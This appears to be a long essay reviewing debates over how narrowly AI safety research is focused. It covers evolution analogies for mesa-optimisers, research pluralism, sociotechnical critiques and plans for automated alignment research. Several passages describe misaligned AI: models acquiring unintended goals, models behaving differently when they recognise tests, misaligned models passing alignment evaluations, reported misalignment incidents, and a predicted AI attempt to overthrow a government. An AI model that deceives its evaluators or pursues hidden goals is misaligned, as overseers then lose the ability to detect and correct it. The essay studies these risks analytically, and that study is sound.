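Natural selection is a kind of search that favours genes which leave more copies of themselves. Over many generations it produced human beings, who make plans and have goals of their own. People want food, affection and status. In our ancestors' environment, wanting these things tended to go with leaving descendants, but very few people have ever wanted to maximise copies of their genes. When the environment changed, people could satisfy their wants without leaving descendants, as in Soares's example of birth control.

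In the AI version of this analogy, the training process corresponds to natural selection, the training objective to gene copying, and the trained model to the human. If the analogy holds, a model could learn to pursue something that merely correlated with high scores during training. Researchers call such a model a mesa-optimiser, meaning an optimiser that another optimiser produced.

One part of the argument transfers well because it doesn't depend on biology. Suppose a model could have either of two goals that would make it act identically in every training situation. Both would earn the same score, so the scores wouldn't push training toward the intended goal. The difference would appear only in a situation where the goals lead to different actions. This shows that the wrong goal can survive training, but not how often that happens.

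Other parts of the comparison with evolution may not apply to AI training. Natural selection works on genes, which influence how a brain grows and learns, and a person's particular goals form during their life. A training algorithm directly adjusts the connections that produce a model's behaviour. Learning within one human life might therefore be a better comparison, and many people do grow up valuing roughly what their parents taught them. Developers can also plan ahead, which evolution cannot do. If they notice the problem, they can add training situations in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour, or stop and start again. Finally, people generally agree that humans have goals, but a trained model might have only a large collection of habits that never add up to a goal.

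Kulveit, Hadshar and colleagues recommend this kind of sorting when a map is applied to a new region, separating the features that belong to the original setting from those that might hold more widely. Ammann suggests also using several maps and placing more trust in whatever they agree on. Cancer provides another map. Most cells in a body serve the whole organism, but a cancerous cell stops responding to the rest and multiplies at the organism's expense. The principal-agent problem in economics is a third, in which someone hires a person to act for them whose interests differ from their own.

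How strongly this agreement supports the claim depends on whether the analogies are independent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds are even that trained systems will pick up unintended goals, and that each of three analogies is three times as likely to support this claim if it is true as if it is false. If the analogies are independent, the odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If all three rest on one shared assumption, they amount to a single piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%. Cancer and human desires are both products of natural selection, and the employees in the economist's example are human, so these three analogies are probably much less independent than their origins in separate academic fields would suggest.

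### Shimi's argument that the evidence is scattered

Ammann wants different perspectives partly so that they can check one another. Adam Shimi, who ran the Refine programme at Conjecture, wants them because he thinks people with different training find different evidence.

Shimi imagines the problem as a space with many dimensions that contains pieces of evidence. Nobody can take in the whole space, so each researcher simplifies it in a way that reveals some pieces and hides others. Education strongly influences how a person does this. For example, Shimi says that Wentworth approaches alignment like a statistical physicist and Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist, and that they come up with very different ideas as a result. When most of the evidence is concentrated in one place, a field can do well by sending everyone there. In alignment, he believes, the evidence is spread out,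 and no single approach will collect enough of it.

His best examples come from Hasok Chang's history of chemistry. Early in the nineteenth century, chemists could measure that water contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom must weigh 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms, the oxygen atom must weigh 16 times as much. Chemists therefore needed to know either the formula or the atomic weights to work out the other. Some groups relied only on weights, others on the volumes of gases, on which atoms could replace one another in a compound, or on what an electric current could separate. Each system had flaws and worked best on certain substances. By the 1860s chemists had combined several of these systems and agreed on essentially the formulas used today.

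Chemists faced a similar puzzle when they passed an electric current through water. Hydrogen came off at one wire and oxygen at the other, sometimes inches apart. If the current was splitting water molecules, why didn't both gases appear in the same place? Chemists pursued several incompatible explanations for decades, and Chang argues that the eventual answer, a theory of charged particles already present in the liquid, drew on three rival systems.

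Shimi doesn't recommend variety everywhere. Newtonian mechanics made a great deal of progress with one approach. Historical linguists, nearly all using one method, have reconstructed much of the sound system of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European languages. They assume that systematic similarities between languages come from a common ancestor and that most differences come from changes in pronunciation. He thinks a field should commit fully to one paradigm when it has one rich source of evidence and only one productive way to make the problem concrete. It should pursue several approaches when it has several sources of evidence, and several versions of the problem when more than one version is producing results. He is much more cautious about letting researchers pick different problems, because he shares Wentworth's worry that they would drift to the easier ones.

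This rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how the evidence is distributed until after the research is done. Historians can see that chemistry needed several systems and that linguistics managed with one, but a chemist in 1810 could not have known this. Shimi accepts that his model still needs criteria that people could apply to a field like alignment. He also set aside limits on money, staff and how many ideas a person can hold in mind so that he could work out the ideal strategy first, but these are the limits that concern defenders of a narrower focus.

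Another weakness of the historical cases is that scientists could test their ideas directly, as the rival chemists could with water. Shimi offers a partial answer from archaeology, where nobody can observe the events being studied. Researchers reconstructed the fifth-century burning of two people in a pit at the Maya city of Tikal by combining damage to the bones, chemical traces of where the victims came from, missionaries' reports, oral traditions, architecture and carved images. No one method would have been enough. But future AI has left no physical traces like the ones archaeologists use. AI safety researchers can only reason from its likely resemblance to things that exist now, and they disagree about which things those are.

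### Agendas for other designs

A few research agendas assume AI designs other than the chatbots and agents that companies now sell. As of 2026, some of these designs are much closer to existing than others.

Steven Byrnes works on the assumption that someone will build AGI that learns and forms motives in roughly the way a human brain does. He thinks part of the brain learns about the world almost from nothing during a person's life, while older parts supply built-in drives that make some outcomes feel good and others bad. He is looking for a set of drives that would lead a machine to develop real concern for people or, failing that, a way for its makers to keep close control over its motives. Ammann singles out his work because it tries to turn the brain analogy into a safety proposal, rather than only borrowing methods from neuroscience to interpret models. The work depends heavily on learning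 how human social instincts work, and as of 2026 nobody has built the kind of system it is meant to prepare for.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to block another AI's proposed actions when it estimates that the risk of harm is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the idea. The argument from evolution makes it hard to assume that such a system would lack agency, since training it only to predict well does not guarantee that it contains nothing goal-directed. The leading AI companies in 2026, by contrast, are competing to sell agents.

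Other researchers want AI systems with formal safety guarantees. They assume a design with a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a checker that proves the system's actions will stay within those limits, or at least calculates the probability that they won't. Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Shimi gives a relevant example from computer security, where attackers can exploit a chip's power consumption, which formal descriptions of the system usually omit. Engineers already prove useful properties of small programs and well-understood machines, but as of 2026 nobody has a world model or a definition of harm good enough to do this for a general-purpose assistant.

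The last agenda is about groups of AI systems. Ammann expects many systems that interact with one another and with people, whereas most early discussion of AI risk was about one powerful system. Researchers in this area want the whole group to behave safely, which doesn't follow from each member behaving safely by itself. Ammann would like an equivalent of interpretability for groups, to explain why interacting agents do what they do, though when interviewed she thought the field was extremely far from having one. She would also like a "vertical" game theory for relationships between a whole and its parts, such as a firm and its employees or a body and its cells. Ordinary game theory mostly covers players on the same level, such as two firms.

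The Hugging Face breach made it obvious that collectives of AI agents now exist. Researchers can experiment with them directly, which they cannot do with a brain-like AGI. A few years ago, research on these collectives looked like a bet on a different kind of AI design, but it has turned out to be partly about current systems. Some of what the critics wanted may now happen without anyone persuading mainstream researchers to change their assumptions.

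### Whether the space is too large to explore

An obvious objection is that the space of possible designs is too large to sample. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many. A hundred research agendas for unusual designs would still cover essentially none of that space, and people will never build most of those designs. On this view, the claim that future AI might be different is true but useless, and researchers should study the systems they have.

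The usual reply is that only the designs people can reach need attention. A commenter under MinibearRex's post argued in 2012 that possible AIs may be practically boundless, but a few tens of thousands of researchers will produce only a finite number of them in the near future, though those few could still be spread over a large region of the space of possible designs. Another commenter there noted that we can infer almost nothing about whether anyone will build a type of mind from the share of that space it occupies. Developers aim for something rather than picking designs at random, and they get either what they aimed for or a near miss.

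I think this reply works, but it weakens the critics' case. If developers mostly build systems similar to the ones they already have, then the reachable region lies mostly around current models, and tinkering is a sensible way to explore it. Yudkowsky's enormous number is then no longer a reason to spread research widely. The critics can still make a narrower claim, that a few specific departures from current designs are likely enough, and different enough in their risks, to deserve some work before they arrive.

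The amount of work needed depends on what "reachable" means. A company could build far fewer systems in six months with a million dollars than the whole industry could in ten years, and each new system may help people build others that were out of reach before. The amount also depends on how suddenly danger can increase between similar designs. Researchers who stay one step ahead will get a warning if each system is only slightly more harmful than similar ones. They may not if a small change in design can turn a mostly harmless system into a disastrous one, and work on more distant designs then becomes more valuable, even though it is less reliable.

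Research can also change which AI designs can be built. *The space of systems and the space of maps* makes this point in general terms, and Bengio's project is a clear example. A forecaster might think the first very powerful system is unlikely to be a non-agentic Scientist AI, and conclude that studying the design is a poor use of time. Bengio's supporters can accept the forecast but reject the conclusion, because they are trying to make the design more likely. Researchers who are only preparing for a design that others might build can't make this argument. Byrnes's work, for instance, has to be judged largely on how likely brain-like AGI is, and on how much of what he learns would still be useful if it is never built.

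## The claim that the field shares assumptions about values and society

Critics who worry about unfamiliar AI designs mostly accept the usual view that the problem is how to stop a powerful system from acting against people's wishes, but they doubt that researchers are studying the right systems. Other critics object to this view of the problem because it leaves out whose wishes count and what kind of society the system will enter.

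### Who decides what counts as safety

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made an early version of this objection in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda behind this research was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it, could limit the dangers.

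Suppose a landlord uses a language model to screen tenants. The model follows the landlord's instructions exactly, never lies and never tries to gain power, so it would pass most alignment tests. But if every landlord in the city buys the same model, one mistake can shut a person out of every flat. Testing the model alone would not reveal this harm, because it depends on who bought the model and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

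Some people think that using the word "safety" for such cases only causes confusion. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund, quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, said that preventing human extinction is obviously different from making an image generator produce more diverse pictures. His example caricatures what Lazar and Nelson want, but a funder who pays for "AI safety" needs to know which harms the work is meant to prevent.

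In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that don't fit this definition. Work on the tenant problem would qualify under it. But even if everyone adopted the definition, people could still rank the harms differently, and someone who thinks extinction is likely would spend very little on tenants.

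Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) also want to change the ranking. In *AI going rogue?*, they review the unstated assumptions behind arguments that AI could destroy humanity. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society uses AI, because any AI future has to emerge from that use. But a catastrophe would emerge from it too, so this reason doesn't tell us how much attention catastrophes deserve.

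The sociotechnical critics are also vague about who should have a say. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. In its own account of the meeting, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society points out that community advocacy groups are missing from much safety work, but doesn't say exactly what their role should be. People who agree that tenants should be consulted, for example, would still have to decide which tenants, about which decisions, and what happens if they disagree with the engineers.

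### Where the shared assumptions might come from

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues offer a sociological explanation. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to future generations) and people who study threats to human existence have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examine how this community sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

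Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the debates on the forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers from the same forums on how to make such models safer. The same people tell the student what is true about AI and what is worth doing. Wentworth complained that such groups recruit people with too little technical knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues are more interested in the moral convictions that members pick up along with the technical claims.

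Their study describes the field shortly after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded many of these groups. It can't show that the community is wrong, because people can learn true beliefs from their friends. But it gives outsiders a reason to discount the community's agreement, since many members learned their views from the same sources. Universities might have supplied some independent criticism, but as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out, these researchers built their own intellectual community outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

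AI safety researchers don't agree about everything. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on seventeen interviews with safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, found more disagreement than its author had expected. But one of the interview questions was which research would do most to reduce existential risk, and the experts could disagree about that without asking whether existential risk was the right target.

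### What published safety research covers

The field looks much broader if "AI safety" means everything that academics publish on making AI safe. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning along with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They finished searching on 1 November 2023, so their results leave out later work. They found 2,666 papers in the databases and another 117 by following citations from eleven influential works. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

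Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data contain errors or unusual cases. The second was lack of monitoring, which includes research on understanding opaque models. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes proofs that an agent might tamper with its own reward and the few papers that directly discuss AI as a threat to humanity's existence. They conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of safety engineering in fields like aviation, and that it should have room for people who don't share the worry about extinction. They still want research on extinction risk to continue.

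This doesn't refute Ahmed and colleagues. A search for "robust" will turn up many papers about noisy data, and the review leaves out online forums and most preprints, where the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe does much of its work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Someone who works on image classification for blurred photographs may never have heard of Wentworth or Soares. So the review shows that people with other assumptions were working on safety, but not that the two groups learned from each other.

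### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

The best-known division of this kind is between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, think two complaints keep the groups apart. People in AI ethics say speculation about unlikely catastrophes diverts money and attention from present harms, which fall mostly on marginalised people. From an engineering point of view, calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to help anyone building a model.

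Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, four on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics or trustworthy AI. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers whose main topic, judging by the title and abstract, was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

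Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label the papers. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as safety, those that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both counted as mixed. They labeled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. They then drew a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

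They also found that a few people connect the two sides. If you trace the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of these chains. (The study's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging links to 5% of *papers*, but the detailed results are about authors.)

The 83.1% of links that stay within a community is less dramatic when compared with chance. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within their own community. These percentages imply that out of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross. If everyone kept the same number of links but chose partners regardless of community, about 506 links would still stay within a community, so the separation to explain is the difference between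 51% and 83%.

Some of that difference comes from how authors are labelled. Two authors are linked if they wrote a paper together, and that paper counts towards both their labels. Suppose Ana and Ben each have two papers in the set, one of them joint. Half of Ana's record is also half of Ben's, so they will often get the same label even if their other papers have nothing in common. An author with only safety papers could never have a co-author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both.

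By the study's definition, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. But the 1,000 links above include no separate category for mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each of them to one side when they calculated the 83.1%.

The study's network of papers, which links two papers if they share an author, is more informative because it labels each paper by its own keywords. In it, 71.2% of links stay within a community, compared with about 52% expected by chance, and safety papers have slightly more links to ethics papers than to each other. Part of the remaining separation arises because someone who writes one safety paper is likely to write another. Safety and ethics researchers do seem to prefer working within their own community, but they have far more contact than the phrase "deeply insular" in the study's abstract suggests.

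The result about bridges is even weaker evidence about safety and ethics in particular, because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their subject. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels among the same authors, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains, compared with 88.1% with the real labels.

The study's results on distance are also mixed. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

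Some of the divide comes from the choice of keywords. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about why a model's decisions are hard to understand could end up on opposite sides because of their vocabulary. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety terms and 56% for the ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller added the language model to reduce these errors, and it agreed with one human annotator on 109 of 120 decisions about which papers to keep and with another on 113. But the safety and ethics labels still came from the keywords.

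The study leaves out preprints and company reports, where many of the safety groups in this debate publish, while two of its three specialist conferences are the main venues for AI ethics. Even a perfect record of who works with whom would not show whether safety researchers think alike. Researchers in two completely separate communities may still disagree with others in their own community about nearly everything, and communities that work together constantly may share the same mistake. A separate count is needed to show how safety researchers divide among technical agendas.

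*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) did include preprints, and compared topics instead of co-authors. It covered 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of 35 labs and of individual researchers. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and harms that people already experience, and the safety papers more on risks that might come from more capable AI. Both sets raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Some difference was to be expected because the two sets came from different sources, so the overlap is the more convincing finding.

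Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the groups work on these common problems without first trying to settle their philosophical differences. They are wary of dividing the work so that one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment, because problems that involve both can go unstudied.

### Intelligence as one capacity or many

Some disagreements about risk may start with disagreements about intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two views. Realists believe intelligence is a single general capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists believe it consists of many abilities, each tied to particular surroundings, with no common scale for ranking them.

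Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence is a good example of realism. It takes an agent π and gives it a score V in every environment μ. It then multiplies each score by a weight w for that environment and adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Suppose the only environments are a desert and a forest, and two animals have made-up scores in each. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far and in what direction it has walked, so it scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest. Another animal navigates by landmarks and scores 0.3 in the desert and 0.8 in the forest. If the environments have equal weight, the second animal wins by 0.55 to 0.50. If the desert has 80% of the weight, the ant wins by 0.74 to 0.40. A realist needs a principled way to choose the weights, and a pluralist doubts that there is one.

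Oldenburg and colleagues use this distinction to explain why researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same results. For example, language models improve smoothly as developers make them bigger. Realists tend to see this as progress towards general intelligence, so they worry about a system that surpasses people at everything and look for alignment methods that would work in any setting. Pluralists see models getting better at tests that people happened to choose. They worry about specific harms, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, and want separate safeguards for each setting.

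But these views of risk follow only loosely from the views of intelligence. An AI system that was better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning could be extremely dangerous even if those were three unrelated skills. Someone who believes in general intelligence can also think that biased hiring software is the more urgent problem. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for such mixed positions. They infer what researchers believe from the methods those researchers use, rather than by asking them. Some of the evidence they cite for pluralism, such as language models' failures at physical common sense, comes from tests published in 2023 and 2024 and is of little use for judging the models of 2026.

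They also admit that pluralism has a drawback. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word is no longer much use. Pluralists might do better to ask how dangerous a system is to those around it.

The field's critics are divided on this question. Ammann hopes to find principles that apply to brains, markets and machines alike, which puts her closer to the realists. A critic who thinks harm always depends on the social setting will probably doubt that such principles would help much. Recruiting both kinds of critic would widen the field, but they might disagree with each other as much as with the mainstream.

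### Whether alignment needs a theory of the good

Supporters of philosophical pluralism in alignment, which is distinct from pluralism about intelligence, were arguing before ChatGPT came out that alignment researchers draw on a small corner of philosophy. They object that these researchers usually expect knowledge to be stored in neural networks rather than in symbols, and machines to learn from data rather than by reasoning. They also say that researchers treat human motives as rewards and rationality as maximising expected value, and judge actions by their outcomes. Philosophers dispute all of these positions.

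This might matter for how an AI system understands promises. Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house. They no longer want to go, and the friend could manage without them, but they go anyway. A researcher who models motives as rewards has to assume that this person finds keeping promises rewarding. A follower of Kant would say they went because they had promised. An AI system that learned about people from the reward model might conclude that people keep promises when they find it rewarding, and fail to learn that a promise is meant to hold even when they don't.

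Defenders of the usual methods reply that a reward can depend on a whole history of actions, including whether someone made a promise, so using the mathematics does not commit anyone to caring only about outcomes. Pluralists accept this but doubt that a system will learn the right pattern just because the mathematics can express it.

Pluralists think Western-trained researchers may be missing useful ideas. Some Confucian thinkers, for instance, hold that social norms matter in themselves, not only because they help individuals get what they want. It also seems reckless to build just one moral theory into a powerful system if we don't know which is right. Countries with different values might be more willing to accept a system that doesn't favour one philosophy. Some pluralists, though, are mainly motivated by respect for people, which they think requires letting people live by different ideals.

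The most important reply is that alignment may not need a theory of the good. Researchers could try to build systems that carry out a particular task in the way the user meant, and nobody has to solve ethics before asking an AI to suggest a policy on student debt or invest some money. Markets, governments and public pressure would determine which tasks people set, much as they do now. The system would need something like common sense, but this could be slightly wrong without causing a disaster, because the system would not be pushing any goal to an extreme. If researchers instead had to define goodness and tell a superintelligent system to maximise it, a small mistake could be disastrous, and they would need all the philosophical help they could get.

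Pluralists answer that common sense includes many value judgments. An AI system that looks after an elderly man has to decide when to let him refuse medicine and when to call his daughter, and families in different cultures would disagree about this. Opponents of pluralism point out that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics, and that language models seem to pick some up from text. That is true, but each child learns the common sense of a particular place, while one company's assistant may serve people in a hundred countries.

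Another objection is that no philosophical tradition, Western or otherwise, developed its ideas to design AI. Buddhist writers, for example, have thought carefully about how people divide the world into separate things. Their work may interest researchers who wonder what happens to an AI system's goals when its concepts change, but it is far from a design for keeping those goals stable. On this view, alignment researchers will mostly have to do new philosophy, although people from several traditions could help.

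Pluralists could strengthen their case by using an idea from a neglected tradition to solve a problem that both sides care about. A good start would be a system that keeps its promises in unfamiliar situations where a system trained in the usual way breaks them. Their opponents would have to show that AI systems still do what people mean as tasks get bigger. Running a whole company raises many more disputed questions about values than helping someone invest their savings, because the system would decide how to treat employees, customers and neighbours. If it simply did what the owner meant, it would settle those questions in the owner's favour.

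Lazar and Nelson would have to show that their objection changes what technical researchers should do. If better housing law is enough to protect the tenants, alignment researchers can leave the problem to lawyers. But if protecting the tenants also requires new tests of the model, such as simulating what happens when every landlord in a city uses it, the usual framing leaves out some technical work.

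## The case for concentrating on today's systems

Researchers who took up harder problems, unfamiliar AI designs or the effects of selling one model to every landlord in a city would have less time for their current work. Defenders of the current focus can agree that some of this neglected work is worth doing and still think it would take too much time from current work. They have four main arguments, each based on a different premise, so a critic who refutes one must still answer the others.

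### Dangerous AI will probably come from current methods

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is the best source for this argument because it states its assumptions openly. It lists five beliefs about how AGI will develop and explains what each one allows the researchers to do. It defines AGI as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

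| Assumption | What DeepMind's researchers conclude |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current paradigm | Design safety measures for systems that learn and search using large amounts of computing power |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | People cannot supervise it alone, so AI systems must help |
| Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Choose measures that fit existing training methods and leave slower, foundational work out of the plan |
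| AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress | AI systems may have to do more of the safety research too |
| Capabilities will not jump unless computing power, data or research effort does | Test the measures on each new system and plan only for the next few increases in scale |

The "current paradigm" here means using more computing power and data, letting systems learn and search, and finding more efficient algorithms. Shah and colleagues expect it to last because it keeps working, because companies have spent heavily on chips and staff suited to it, and because no other approach comes close to matching it. They cite an analysis that found no technical barrier to a training run in 2030 that uses 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did.

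This case depends as much on timing as on method. If AGI could arrive by 2030, a company needs safety measures it can put in place at short notice. Shah and colleagues call these "anytime" measures. They accept that foundational research might eventually bring greater safety benefits, but it could take many years.

They also consider what would happen if they were wrong about the paradigm. If current methods stop producing better systems, much of their work loses its relevance, but much of the danger also goes away. If a new paradigm takes over, the danger remains, and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider our approach".

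The best reply is that safety methods could fail even if the paradigm continues, because each relies on particular features of today's systems that the first dangerous ones may not share. A model that keeps learning after release, for example, would still belong to the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it, but what it learned later could undo its safety training. They call this problem goal drift and defer it to future work, partly because AI systems in 2025 were still poor at learning new skills on the spot. Their evidence included ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% on the original version. This removes one of the reasons for waiting, though it doesn't show that models' goals will drift.

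Someone can also accept that current methods will soon produce dangerous AI and still work on theory. Paul Christiano helped invent training on human feedback. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) says he thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. His main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. He also thinks developers should probably slow down now, which would give slower research more time to produce results.

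DeepMind's plan gives good reasons for a company that might build AGI by 2030 to have safety measures ready, but it doesn't follow that researchers elsewhere should all work on the same thing.

### Researchers need experiments to know whether they are making progress

A researcher who tries to make a language model more honest can at least find out if the method doesn't work, whereas a theorist with no experiment to run may spend years on an idea without learning whether it leads anywhere.

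Nora Ammann, a pluralist, is one of the most persuasive people to make this argument. In 2024 Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000 to PIBBSS and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Ammann, who had just stepped down as the organisation's leader, replied that after its first two years she had not been entirely happy with its research output. She wrote that "theory alone is not the answer". She had seen intriguing theoretical projects produce nothing useful because they had no feedback to guide them or to make researchers turn abstract ideas into something testable.

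Her change of mind was fairly small. She still wanted ambitious research that started from theory, and she didn't think anyone should discard an idea just because it couldn't be tested yet. She thought roughly 10–15% of PIBBSS fellows should do machine-learning experiments, and would have started to worry if the share rose above 20%. A colleague who replied for PIBBSS went a little further, saying that current deep-learning systems were arguably better approximations of future AGI than the other systems available for study. But the colleague added that they were still only proxies, and that researchers who forgot this would make predictable mistakes.

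The argument assumes that experiments on today's models give researchers the right feedback, and recent results cast doubt on this. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests had recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models also increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them. Pluralists can cite Ammann's warning that vague concepts make experiments misleading, and add that improving those concepts is partly theoretical work.

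Defenders can reply that Anthropic learned from its mistake and added new tests, including a hacking exercise that a model can't complete without attacking something off limits. That is a good example of learning by trial and error, but the lesson came from real incidents after the planned experiments had missed the problem. It supports studying real systems more than it supports trusting current tests of them.

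### The field may be too small to spread out

Soares wanted two hundred people to pursue a hundred different agendas, but two people may be too few to make progress on one. Suppose each agenda has the same 2% chance of success as before, but only if at least ten people work on it. A hundred pairs would then achieve nothing, while twenty teams of ten would have about a 33% chance of at least one success.

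Working on the same systems also lets researchers use one another's work. When Anthropic tested whether AI agents could fix common faults in models, it used existing public benchmarks for problems such as deception and privacy violations, as well as Petri, an open-source tool that puts models through simulated conversations and checks for bad behaviour. A group studying a completely different design might have to spend years building equivalent tools before it could test anything.

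The case for a minimum team size is strong, but it doesn't justify putting everyone on one framing. In the example above, a single team of two hundred would need more than a 33% chance of success to do better than the twenty smaller teams. But if all twenty depended on the same false assumption, their combined chance would be zero. We can use formal models of scientific communities to work out more exactly when concentration is better.

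Widening the field also need not take many people away from current work. Kidd praised PIBBSS for recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science, some of whom might never have joined a team that trains language models. Judging each programme alone, he thought MATS had the better mix of research, with about half its projects basic and half applied. But given what MATS and the AI companies already supported, he thought it made sense for PIBBSS to specialise in the speculative research they neglected.

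Researchers might even build on one another's results without sharing assumptions. The senior editors of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that was open for submissions in 2026, include Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents. The journal pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. This process gives researchers from different schools a common way to check one another's work, though it is too early to know whether they will build on that work.

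The shortage of researchers may not last, at least for some kinds of work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

### AI systems may do the harder research

If AI agents can do safety research, people may only need to align the first system that can take over that research, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. Working on the more tractable problems, which Wentworth calls streetlighting, would then be enough, provided it led to a way to align that first system.

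*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes one version of this plan. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. People and agents then study the next generation and estimate how likely it is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which help to assess the generation after that. People hand over more of the work with each generation. Shah and colleagues call a similar process "bootstrapping", and expect that aligned systems will eventually do better alignment research than humans.

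By late 2026 part of this plan was working. In the spring, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In August, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) described a broader test. Claude agents searched the literature, proposed fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, trained models with those fixes and tried again. They improved the results for all ten without making the models less capable, and the best fixes also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models more than four times larger.

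For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop one idea, while the agents could keep testing and revising theirs, according to the project's paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). These faults were also chosen partly because benchmarks could measure success. The paper contrasts them with harder tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem on which Wentworth's imaginary Alice got stuck.

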